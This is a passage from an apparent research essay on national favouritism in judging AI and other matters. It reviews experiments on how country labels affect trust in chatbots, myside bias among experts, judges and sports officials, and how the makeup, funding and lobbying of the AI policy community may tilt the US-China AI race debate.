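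The null result on persuasion is good evidence that Americans don't dismiss arguments from an AI just because they believe it is Chinese. It is much weaker evidence about who they think should control advanced AI. People who object to a Chinese company controlling it are probably worried about the company's intentions rather than the quality of its software. The label did affect how people judged intentions, even though the product was a fictional chatbot with no record.

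Americans also seem more willing to let a technology be used if it is American. In a pilot experiment for *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of an increasingly popular technology, such as an AI system. They varied how advanced the technology was and whether it belonged to the United States, a friendly country or a competitor. Average support for domestic technology was 3.5, whether it was ordinary or advanced. For advanced foreign technology, average support was 2.9 if it belonged to a friendly country and 2.6 if it belonged to a competitor.

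This suggests that people view an ally's AI with some of the suspicion they have for a rival's, and that the suspicion grows with the technology's power. But the pilot is too small to establish the second point. Zhang and Zu's regression also gives friendly ownership a negative sign, which doesn't fit the averages, so the only safe conclusion is that participants preferred domestic technology to foreign. Even that preference need not be favouritism, because the scenarios gave participants reasons to dislike the foreign technology by mentioning competition with the United States and whether the foreign country held free elections.

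Chinese users show a similar split between what they think an AI can do and how they feel about it. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and ChatGPT from 1 to 5. For competence and reliability, DeepSeek scored 3.58 and ChatGPT 3.50, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. For emotional trust, such as willingness to share worries with the system, the scores were 3.44 and 3.18, a gap of 0.38 standard deviations.

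The study compared two real products, so DeepSeek may have scored higher because it handles Chinese better or is easier to reach from China. But the gap depended on how much people trusted the Chinese government's handling of AI. Among those with low trust, DeepSeek and ChatGPT had similar scores for emotional trust, 3.20 and 3.11. Among those with high trust, the scores were 3.68 and 3.25. Both groups rated the same products, so a difference in quality can't easily explain why the gap was much larger in the high-trust group. Users' opinions of their government seem to have carried over to the software, although people who trust the government may also use AI for different things.

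Interviews help explain such scores. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025, and 17 of them strongly preferred Chinese tools. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a teacher describes choosing a Chinese chatbot over ChatGPT as "supporting our own team". An office worker gives a more practical reason, that she could seek redress as a citizen if a Chinese company leaked her data but wouldn't know whom to call if the data ended up in the United States.

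A graduate student in the same study used DeepSeek for most things because she feared that ChatGPT might pass her data to the American government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer found ChatGPT more trustworthy on politics because it would list specific faults of the Chinese government and Chinese chatbots would not. The study shows that someone can prefer her own country's AI out of pride, out of prudence, or for one purpose and not another, and an average score combines all of these. It included only twenty people in one city, so it can't show how common these reasons are.

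Two other projects come closer to a true name-swap with AI. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) reports four studies in which consumers were more likely to adopt content if a domestic AI had generated it. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a seminar abstract from the University of Hong Kong, describes an experiment that attributes an identical model to the home nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. It concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities. In a separate experiment, messages about foreign technological threats significantly reduced positive feelings towards a foreign AI system, so the size of a label effect may depend on what people have recently read.

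The open-source label is a useful addition because it gives a neutral point of comparison. An experiment with only the home and rival labels can't show whether people think unusually well of their own country's model or unusually badly of the rival's. If the home and open-source labels got the same ratings and only the rival's fell, hostility would be a better explanation than favouritism. The same question applies to Li's surveys, in which the American and Chinese publics put their own government first and the rival's last.

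### When a broken promise costs everyone the same

People don't always judge a rival's act more harshly. Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes*, ran parallel experiments in the United States and China with 4,181 people in November 2020, during the two countries' trade war. Participants read that their country was considering a trade agreement with the other of these two countries, an ally, an adversary, or an unidentified country. Some also read that this partner had kept its past trade promises, others read that it had broken them, and the rest read nothing about its record. They then rated the agreement from −3 to +3.

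Broken promises reduced support in both countries, and Schweinberger found that Americans did not differ significantly in how they rated an ally, an adversary or China once they knew that the partner had broken its promises. Her approximate American figures give a more exact picture:

| Americans' support for the agreement | No information | Broken promises | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an ally | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
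| With China | 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 |

Americans seem to have judged promise-breaking by one standard, since they deducted the same amount from an ally as from China. But they started out half a point less willing to deal with China, and that gap remained afterwards. The difference between China and an ally was statistically significant when participants had no information about past promises or read that the partner had kept them, but not when they read that it had broken them. That doesn't show that bad conduct erased the gap, which was about as large when promises had been broken and may have been harder to detect. For Schweinberger's Chinese participants, the partner's identity mattered most when the partner had kept its promises. Their support for an agreement was about 1.7 with a reliable ally and about 1.1 with a reliable adversary such as the United States.

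The experiment is the best available evidence that ordinary Americans and Chinese can apply the same rule to friends and rivals. However, every promise-breaker in it was a foreign country. Schweinberger did not ask whether Americans would forgive the United States for breaking the same promises, and people who judge foreign countries by the same rule may still be lenient towards their own.

### What a name tells people

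If a name-swap test finds a large gap, the main objection to calling it bias is that the same act can mean different things when different actors perform it. For example, nobody would call a homeowner prejudiced for giving a house key to a close friend but not to a stranger. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) raises this objection to two standard designs in research on American politics. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching a conclusion that subjects like or dislike. In the other, they attribute the same information to a party that subjects support or oppose.

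Both designs are meant to change only what subjects want to believe, so that any difference in their reasoning must come from motivation. Tappin and colleagues argue that the designs often change other things too. For example, subjects also infer from a party's name how reliable the information is likely to be, given what they already believe about the party. Country labels have the same weakness, which violates excludability, the requirement that a treatment affect the outcome only through the cause under study.

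A small calculation shows how the label can matter to someone who weighs evidence fairly. Suppose the Ohioan hears that a government has offered to open its AI data centres to inspectors, and she wonders whether it is sincere. She thinks that a sincere government would be twice as likely to make this offer as an insincere one, whichever country it is. The offer then has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that it is twice as probable if the claim of sincerity is true as if it is false. To update, she multiplies her starting odds by 2:

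- She begins 80% confident that Washington is sincere, which is odds of 4 to 1. The offer raises them to 8 to 1, or about 89%.
- She begins 30% confident that Beijing is sincere, which is odds of 3 to 7. The offer raises them to 6 to 7, or about 46%.

She has given the two offers the same weight but believes one and doubts the other. In a name-swap test, her judgment would look like a clear case of reactive devaluation.

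The likelihood ratio may also differ between countries for good reasons. If journalists in one country can easily expose a false promise, an insincere government there has less to gain from making one, so promises made there are stronger evidence. But a government that expects to lose an election in two years may sincerely offer something that its successor will cancel, while one that expects to stay in power can bind itself for longer. These considerations can favour either country, and a name-swap test doesn't distinguish a person who has thought about them from one who is simply loyal to their own country.

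People seem to treat a country's conduct in one field as evidence about its conduct in another. In a second experiment, Schweinberger had participants choose between pairs of trade agreements. Americans chose an agreement about 45% of the time if the partner had broken promises on human rights and about 54% if it had kept them. Military promises mattered about as much, and promises on culture and the environment mattered less. An American who distrusts Chinese control of AI because of how the Chinese government treats dissidents makes the same sort of inference, as does a Chinese person who distrusts American control because of the invasion of Iraq. Such inferences can be sound even when the new proposal contains nothing objectionable.

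The objection shows that a label effect doesn't prove motivated reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was fair. If the Ohioan arrived at her 80% and 30% by years of excusing American misdeeds and remembering Chinese ones, she was biased before the experiment began, and careful updating afterwards preserves that bias. Researchers on partisan belief disagree about a similar question. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes two theories of why members of different parties disagree. One is that they follow different news sources and so know different things. The other is that their wishes affect what they accept as true. The Ohioan and the Sichuanese have read the same things, so different sources can't fully explain why their starting estimates differ so much.

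The objection also has more force in some experiments than in others. Knowing who proposed a peace plan helps predict how the proposer will interpret it, but knowing who made a car that is eight times as deadly is little help in deciding whether it should be on the road, because the death rate already covers what matters. A label effect is better evidence of bias when the name would be less useful to a fair-minded person looking for the right answer, so the car experiment would be stronger evidence than the peace proposals if Stanovich and West had kept everything else the same.

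### Separating prior beliefs from loyalty

Participants have less to guess from an AI company's nationality if researchers give them a full record of its safety incidents, its owners and the laws that bind it. If the gap between ratings of domestic and rival companies shrinks as the record gets longer, it probably came from assumptions about the missing facts. A gap that remains with the full record is harder to explain this way, though participants may disbelieve a favourable record when it belongs to a rival.

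Running the same experiment in both countries can also help separate bias from evidence that both publics share. Let *a* be how much better everyone rates an act under the American name than under the Chinese name because of shared evidence, and let *b* be the bonus that each public gives its own side. If the bonus is equally large in both countries, the gap in ratings is *a* + *b* among Americans and *a* − *b* among Chinese participants. Suppose Americans rate an offer 1.0 point higher under the American name and Chinese participants rate it 0.4 points lower under that name. Half the sum of the two gaps gives *a* = 0.3, and half their difference gives *b* = 0.7. In this invented case, both publics see a small advantage in the American offer, but most of the American gap comes from favouring their own side.

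The calculation fails if one public is more biased than the other, which the research on minimal groups suggests is likely. It also can't show that *b* is motivated reasoning, since Americans and Chinese read different newspapers and might favour their own side because of what they have read. It does distinguish an advantage that both sides acknowledge from one that each side claims for itself. Most of the experiments described here took place in one country, so they can't make this distinction.

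Economists have devised a way to remove the effect of prior beliefs, and researchers could adapt it to rival countries. They would ask the Ohioan a factual question, such as what percentage of last year's serious AI incidents involved American systems, and have her give a figure that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose she says 40. She then receives a message that the true figure is higher. A coin toss determines whether the message comes from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and she has to estimate the chance that it came from the truthful one.

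The correct answer is 50%. She thought "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to send this message. The likelihood ratio is 1, and she can learn nothing about the source from the message. This holds whatever she believed about American AI beforehand, because the experiment uses her own figure as the point of comparison. If she still thinks the source is more likely to be lying when the news is bad for America than when it is good, her prior beliefs can't be the reason. The same test applies to a Chinese participant who answers questions about Chinese systems.

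This only works for questions with a known answer, and nobody knows whose control of advanced AI would be better for the world. But people support their opinions on that question with beliefs that researchers can check, such as how often each government has broken treaties, how many people its police hold without trial, or how many safety commitments its companies have kept.

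## Are experts and officials less prone to it?

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or ordinary members of the public, whereas decisions about advanced AI fall mainly to engineers, diplomats, judges and government advisers. Intelligence helps people get facts right but does little to stop them favouring their own side. Professionals who have promised to be impartial also tend to favour their own country, though the strength of this bias varies with the institution they work for.

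### Intelligence and open-mindedness

Stanovich, West and their colleague Maggie Toplak have repeatedly tested whether cleverer people show less myside bias. In the experiment with the German car and the Ford Explorer, participants above the sample's median for intelligence were as biased as those below it. They also studied 15 opinions that vary with people's own circumstances. Smokers, for instance, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more able half of a large student sample showed no less bias on any of the 15.

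Other psychologists gave subjects descriptions of flawed experiments and asked them to criticise the reasoning. Subjects with better verbal ability gave better criticisms overall, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be harsher on an experiment whose conclusion they disliked.

Ability does help when people are told to set their opinions aside. In one test, subjects must accept that everything people smoke is good for their health and that people smoke cigarettes, and then judge whether it follows that cigarettes are good for health. It does follow, and more able people are better at seeing this because the instructions warn them to ignore what they know. Stanovich and his colleagues think that intelligence gives people the capacity to separate an argument from their opinion of its conclusion, but that they rarely use it without a prompt. Few people get such a prompt outside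 courtrooms, and a foreign ministry analyst writing about which country could be trusted with superintelligence is unlikely to be reminded to set her nationality aside.

Most of these studies used university students, who vary less in ability than the general population. This can hide a real relationship, much as a study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly matters. Stanovich repeats this caveat in an interview, Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*. Studies of students also can't show how twenty years of experience in arms control affects judgment. Knowledge of a particular subject may help more than general ability. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* reports that students who knew more about a disputed scientific topic paid less disproportionate attention to the side they agreed with, and afterwards listed arguments for the two sides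 more evenly.

Psychologists measure "actively open-minded thinking" with questionnaires that ask, for example, whether people should always consider evidence against their beliefs. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) reports that high scorers are less superstitious and do better on most tests of rational thinking, but do not show less myside bias. Part of the reason may be that the questions don't specify a belief. Someone who agrees that people should revise their beliefs may be thinking of which supermarket has the better deli counter, and Stanovich and Toplak doubt that she would agree so readily if the belief were that she was right to vote against Donald Trump.

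*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, a preregistered study, reports a similar result. The researchers predicted in advance that open-minded thinkers would show less myside bias, but found that they showed slightly more. The association disappeared once the researchers controlled for party affiliation, which leaves no sign that open-mindedness helped. An adviser may be sincere when she says she would change her mind about American leadership if the evidence changed, but her saying so is weak evidence that she would.

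### Seeing bias in other people

People generally think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 653 Canadians and Americans about 14 biases, with each participant rating seven. About 330 rated in-group favouritism in themselves and in the average respondent, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much so"). They gave themselves 3.98 on average and the average respondent 4.48, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Participants also rated themselves as less biased than the average respondent on the other 13 biases.

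People who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots. Their view of themselves would be reasonable if they really were less biased, so in a second experiment with 404 people the researchers also measured six biases directly. For five of the six, people who claimed to be less prone to a bias than others were not detectably less prone to it.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the question format produces much of the blind spot. Researchers usually tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask how much the average person shows it. Participants who agree are taking the researcher's word for it, but the researcher hasn't said that they show the bias themselves. The blind spot may therefore be less a failure of self-knowledge than it seems. It also appears outside laboratory questionnaires. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic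 experts see bias as a problem in other examiners' work but much less so in their own.

*Bias in bias recognition*, which concerns myside bias specifically, likewise found that people thought existing opinions swayed others but not themselves. In an argument over who should lead in AI, for example, an American official and a Chinese scientist would be quick to see each other as biased towards their own countries, and both may be right.

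### Do better reasoners polarise more?

Some researchers have argued that good reasoning makes the problem worse. The legal scholar Dan Kahan suggested that most people benefit from holding their group's opinions on public questions. One voter's mistake about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends' trust by disagreeing with them about it. If Kahan is right, people who reason well should be better at finding grounds for the opinions that keep them in good standing with their group.

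Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, tested this with 1,750 American adults. They first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One of them says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. (It is five cents, which 13% got right.) Kahan then told some participants that people who accept climate change do better on the test, told others that sceptics do better, and told the rest nothing about either. All of them rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of whether someone is reflective and open-minded:

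| What participants read | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate views | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Climate sceptics do worse | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Climate sceptics do better | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Everyone had just taken the same test. Each side judged the test more favorably when it made their own side look good, and neither side did this significantly more than the other.

When participants read that sceptics do better, the partisan gap in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points (±19) wider among people who had solved two puzzles than among those who had solved none. When they read that sceptics do worse, it was 8 points (±11) wider, so there may have been no difference. The 2013 study therefore supports Kahan's theory in only one of its two conditions.

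A later experiment by Kahan and three colleagues became the best-known evidence for the theory. Participants judged from a table of figures whether a skin cream or a gun control policy had worked. For example, a table might show that 25 cases improved and 7 got worse with a policy, while 32 improved and 18 got worse without it. The policy did better, because 78% of cases improved with it and 64% without it, even though 32 is the larger number. Participants who were good with numbers read the table more accurately than other participants when it concerned the skin cream, or when it concerned gun control and the answer suited their politics. When the answer went against their politics, their skill gave them no advantage.

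Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce that last result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. In emails on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), Kahan complained that people were announcing failures to replicate from studies that had too few participants or differed in design. Stagnaro and colleagues addressed this by recruiting 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, about twice the original number, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable.

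Participants were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's prediction, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Results on climate change are also mixed. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people treated two opposing studies more evenly, but it was unclear whether numeracy reduced the tendency to favour the study that suited their views.

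It now looks doubtful that clever people are more biased than others, and just as doubtful that they are free of bias. In the data from Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people are right more often but still do worse when the truth is unwelcome. The 9.3-point gap narrowed only to 8.1 when the researchers accounted for participants' prior beliefs, which answers part of the objection that Tappin and his co-authors raised against name-swap tests. An AI expert probably judges a Chinese model's capabilities better than a layperson does, but she should still expect her errors to favour her own country.

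Simpler evidence seems to reduce the bias. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues showed British participants a similar table about whether Muslim prayer rooms affect support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but putting the percentages in the table, in a second experiment, reduced it substantially. Few questions about who should control AI come with percentages that settle them, so the evidence specialists work with is usually more like the harder table.

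All of these experiments concern American or European party politics. Party loyalty may be more divisive than national loyalty in peacetime, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to judgments about the United States and China.

### Judges and the states that appoint them

International judges are a harder test, because their job is to be impartial between countries. The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which settles legal disputes between states, has 15 judges of different nationalities, each of whom promises to act impartially. A state without a judge of its own nationality on the bench may appoint one for the case.

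In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that the court's judges favour the states that appoint them. Judges voted for their home state about 90% of the time. That figure alone doesn't prove bias, since the home state might often have had the better case. But the study also found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own, and it is hard to see why a country would have better legal arguments when the judge comes from an equally rich country.

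Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* found that in cases from 2005 to 2016, judges still favoured their home or appointing states, and also states with the same majority language. Dyevre's *Decision Making on the World Court* (2025) used votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale according to who voted with whom, and compared this with a similar scale for countries in the United Nations General Assembly. The judges divided along much the same lines as their governments. Dyevre had to leave out unanimous decisions, which can't reveal a division, so the results may make the court look more partisan than it is.

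A judge could vote this way in good faith. Governments have a say in who becomes a judge, and they may pick lawyers who already share their views. Lawyers who trained in similar legal systems may also honestly read a treaty the same way. The pattern may therefore be partly a selection effect, and a future court for AI disputes could show it too if governments chose its members.

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European governments, has a better record. *US Influence In International Trade Courts* cites a 2008 study by the political scientist Erik Voeten, in which geopolitics and legal culture did not seem to influence the court's judges. Voeten found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own governments. However, judges from formerly socialist countries were more inclined to rule against theirs, perhaps because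 they wanted to correct a kind of injustice they knew well.

### Ski jumping and figure skating

Sport gives a cleaner measure, because several judges score the same performance at the same time. If a Norwegian judge scores Norwegian jumpers higher than the other judges do over hundreds of jumps, the jumpers' quality can't explain the difference. Researchers have found national bias of this kind in ski jumping, figure skating, gymnastics and dressage.

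National bias among ski-jumping judges is small in points but can matter in a close contest. Judges give style marks of up to 20 in steps of half a point. Science Norway, a popular science site, describes a study in which the bias for one country came to 0.22 points, equivalent to adding an undeserved half-point to 44 jumps in every 100. Judges' marks for a single jump typically differed by about 0.3 points. The bias was greater among judges from countries that score worse on an index of perceived corruption. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that countries differ in how far they accept bending rules for one's own side. They did not suggest that the judges were bribed.

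*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) compared two Olympic sports in which judges favour compatriots. It found that judges seemed to adjust their bias to the stakes, to how closely people were watching, and to how subjective the scoring was. This counts against the view that national bias is purely unconscious, because people can't adjust a bias to the circumstances without some sense of what they are doing.

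When a ski jumper had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges tended to mark him down a little, which offset the compatriot's favouritism. In figure skating, judges appeared to trade votes and mark in blocs, so a skater with a compatriot on the panel could gain from the other judges as well.

Zitzewitz traces some of the difference to judges' careers. Biased ski-jumping judges were less likely to get an Olympic appointment, while biased figure-skating judges were more likely to get one. Ski jumping's international federation chose the Olympic judges, but in figure skating the national federations chose them (Zitzewitz, 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*), and a national federation that wants medals has little reason to send its fairest judge.

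Vote trading became a public scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics. The Christian Science Monitor's *How biases can help with decisions* reports that a French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her federation had pressed her to favour the Russian pair over the Canadians, who later received a duplicate gold medal. The International Skating Union then reformed its rules and, among other changes, hid which judge had given which mark. The secrecy was meant to stop judges from checking whether a partner had kept a bargain, but it also stopped outsiders from spotting bias. Zitzewitz later found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew slightly after the reform.

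Training alone can't explain these results, since the judges in both sports were experts. Whether expertise makes officials fairer seems to depend largely on who appoints them and what happens to those who show favouritism. An inspector of AI laboratories who depends on her own government for her next job has the same incentive to favour her country as the figure-skating judges.

### AI researchers and foreign-policy elites

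People who build AI systems know more than the public about how the technology works, but that doesn't make them experts on governments. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences which organisations they trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook.

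National loyalty explains only some of this distrust. Researchers in Western countries might distrust Chinese companies for being foreign, but they also distrust Facebook, which is American, and one wouldn't expect strong patriots to distrust militaries. The researchers may still have favoured their own profession, since scientific organisations consist of people like them. A physicist who wants scientists to control a dangerous technology has a similar conflict of interest to a general who wants the army to control it.

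The overall averages also depend on who replied, and the ranking of companies might have been different if most respondents had worked for Chinese laboratories. Comparing researchers who grew up in China with those who grew up in the West is more informative, because both groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences. Their shared expertise would be a plausible explanation if both groups distrusted the same companies, but if each group trusted the companies from home, expertise would not have removed the bias. The survey took place in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to which companies researchers trust now.

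Researchers have studied foreign-policy elites much more. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer gathered 162 pairs of results from experiments on both elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the difference in how the two groups make decisions. They often assume that officials and legislators think differently from ordinary citizens because of their experience and access to information. Kertzer also examined 43 years of American polling on foreign policy. Elites and the public did hold different opinions, but much of the gap came from basic differences in the groups' makeup, such as education, and less from expertise in foreign affairs.

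Few of those experiments were about in-group favouritism, so they don't prove that diplomats favour their own country as much as voters do, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that diplomats are different. Officials, unlike judges in The Hague, also have the job of advancing their country's interests, which gives them a motive to say that its lead in AI would be best for the world whether or not that is true.

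## Who takes part in the debate, and does that tilt it?

Kertzer traced much of the gap between foreign-policy elites and the public to the kinds of people who become elites. Who takes part may similarly shape the debate about advanced AI. If most participants live in one country, they can reach an apparent consensus in that country's favour even if each of them reasons well.

### How eighty voices in a hundred look like a consensus

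At a hypothetical conference of 80 American and 20 Chinese experts, 70% of each group think a lead by their own country would be better for the world, and the rest favour a lead by the other country. An American lead then has the support of 56 Americans and 6 Chinese, or 62 of the 100 experts. If the organisers had invited 50 experts from each country, opinion would have split evenly, so the majority for an American lead comes entirely from who was invited.

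In general, if a share *s* of the room is American and a share *h* of each group favours its own country, the share in favour of an American lead is *sh* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*). This assumes that nothing except home country affects people's views. In reality, one country's lead may well be better, and evidence of this might persuade some people in both groups. Suppose such evidence raises support for an American lead by 10 points among Americans and Chinese alike:

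| Support for an American lead (%) | Americans | Chinese | Room of 80 and 20 | Room of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer home, no evidence either way | 70 | 30 | 62 | 50 |
| 70% prefer home, evidence favours America | 80 | 40 | 72 | 60 |
| 90% prefer home, no evidence either way | 90 | 10 | 74 | 50 |

A journalist counting opinions in the lopsided room would find about the same level of agreement, 72% or 74%, whether the experts had real evidence favoring America or only a strong preference for their own country. Separate figures for each country's experts would help her tell which, but with only 20 Chinese experts present, their figure could easily be off by ten points.

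Migration can also distort comparisons between countries. In the room where 70% prefer home, four of the six Chinese experts who favour an American lead might emigrate to the United States. Then 60 of 84 American residents would favour America (71%) and 14 of 16 Chinese residents would favour China (88%). Nobody would have changed their mind, and 62 experts would still favour America, but the experts in China would look much more partisan than those in America.

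Organisations can become more uniform when dissenters leave. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, researchers who were alarmed by the pace of progress at OpenAI left to found Anthropic, now one of its main competitors. Those who stayed were presumably more comfortable with that pace, on average, than the staff had been before the departures.

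### Why compatriots hear the same evidence

The 70% in the example could arise without loyalty. Someone can weigh everything she has heard fairly and still favour her own country because what she hears is skewed towards it.

American and Chinese AI researchers have long been drifting apart in whom they work with and whom they cite, according to *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of three decades of scientific publications. Britain and Germany have drawn closer only to the United States, and developing countries only to China. If a British researcher agrees with an American one about China, this is weaker support for their shared view than it would be if British researchers worked equally with both sides. The study covers only scientific papers, though, and opinions about governments also spread through newspapers and conversation.

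Official rules further limit who takes part. The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, so nearly everyone who advises it on Chinese AI using secret intelligence is American. These advisers can't show their evidence to outsiders, so a Chinese expert can't point out a possible misreading. Chinese experts also need visas to speak at conferences in Washington, as Americans do in Beijing.

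The specialist field is small enough for a few employers and funders to influence who is in it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical roles and 500 in others such as policy. In *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor who tried to list every organisation in the field reports repeatedly finding the same people in senior positions at different organisations. A colleague explained that these people were often funders who had become leaders or advisers of the groups they funded.

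Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the think tanks that the publication Transformer names as influences on the Biden administration's thinking about AI and China. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If a funder mostly picks people who already share its concerns, several offices will get similar advice even if each specialist reasons independently. The offices may then mistake this agreement for confirmation.

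### Where the participants live

There is no complete list of people who take part in the debate, so the available figures come from groups that overlap with it. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied many of the people and much of the money for work on AI risk. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. About 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Respondents living in the United States therefore outnumbered those living in China by roughly ten to one or more.

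The survey had 2,078 respondents, and nobody knows how well they represent the movement. Less committed members were probably less likely to reply, and an organiser can raise a small country's numbers by urging everyone to take part. Some respondents also live outside the country where they grew up. About 12% of those living in the United States came from another country, as did 34% of those in the United Kingdom and 62% of those in Switzerland.

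Elsey and Moss found the most respondents in London (6.7%), followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Washington's share has been rising, perhaps because more members are working on policy. These figures are only a rough guide to where the staff of AI safety and governance organisations live, because most respondents have other jobs.

Chinese researchers are much more visible in publications. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown found that about 21% of English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 had at least one author from an American organisation, and 12% had one from a Chinese organisation. Research on bias in AI systems is more lopsided. *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 1,145 authors in the United States, 241 in China and 183 in the United Kingdom.

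| Group counted | United States | China | Americans or US articles for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 1.7 |
| Authors of research on AI bias | 1,145 | 241 | 4.8 |
| Effective altruism survey, 2024 | 34.4% | under about 3.5% | about 10 or more |

The rows measure different things, so the exact ratios matter less than how much they vary. Someone who judged the worldwide discussion of AI risk from effective altruism meetings would think that almost no one in China worked on the subject, though journals contain thousands of articles on it by Chinese researchers. Even ETO's count probably understates China's contribution, because it leaves out everything written in Chinese.

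Official bodies recruit more widely for their reports, but governments decide who takes part. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote. Its advisory panel has members from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, but the panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy. The British government commissioned the report and hosts its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair.

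According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 list of panel members, the countries with seats on the panel are those that Britain had invited to its AI Safety Summit. Each government nominates a representative and, much as with judges at the International Court of Justice, may choose someone who already agrees with it. A Chinese nominee may therefore not reflect the range of opinion among Chinese scientists. The contributor list gives people's employers, so a Chinese citizen who works in Toronto would appear with a Canadian affiliation.

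### Who has paid for the claim that America must win

People with money at stake have done much to spread the claim that America must beat China in AI. In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. According to Transformer, American companies then began citing China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, for example, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

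The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, analysed how the argument had spread to competition law by 2023. A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that competition bills in the House of Representatives threatened national security. Twelve former security officials made a similar argument in a letter, and the news outlet Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or otherwise linked to big technology companies.

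Lobbyists later used the same argument against rules on AI safety. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would let China take the lead. Meta, Facebook's parent company, funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, using it to justify requests on subjects from data centres to copyright.

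Companies that sell to the military have a more direct interest. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge secret project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

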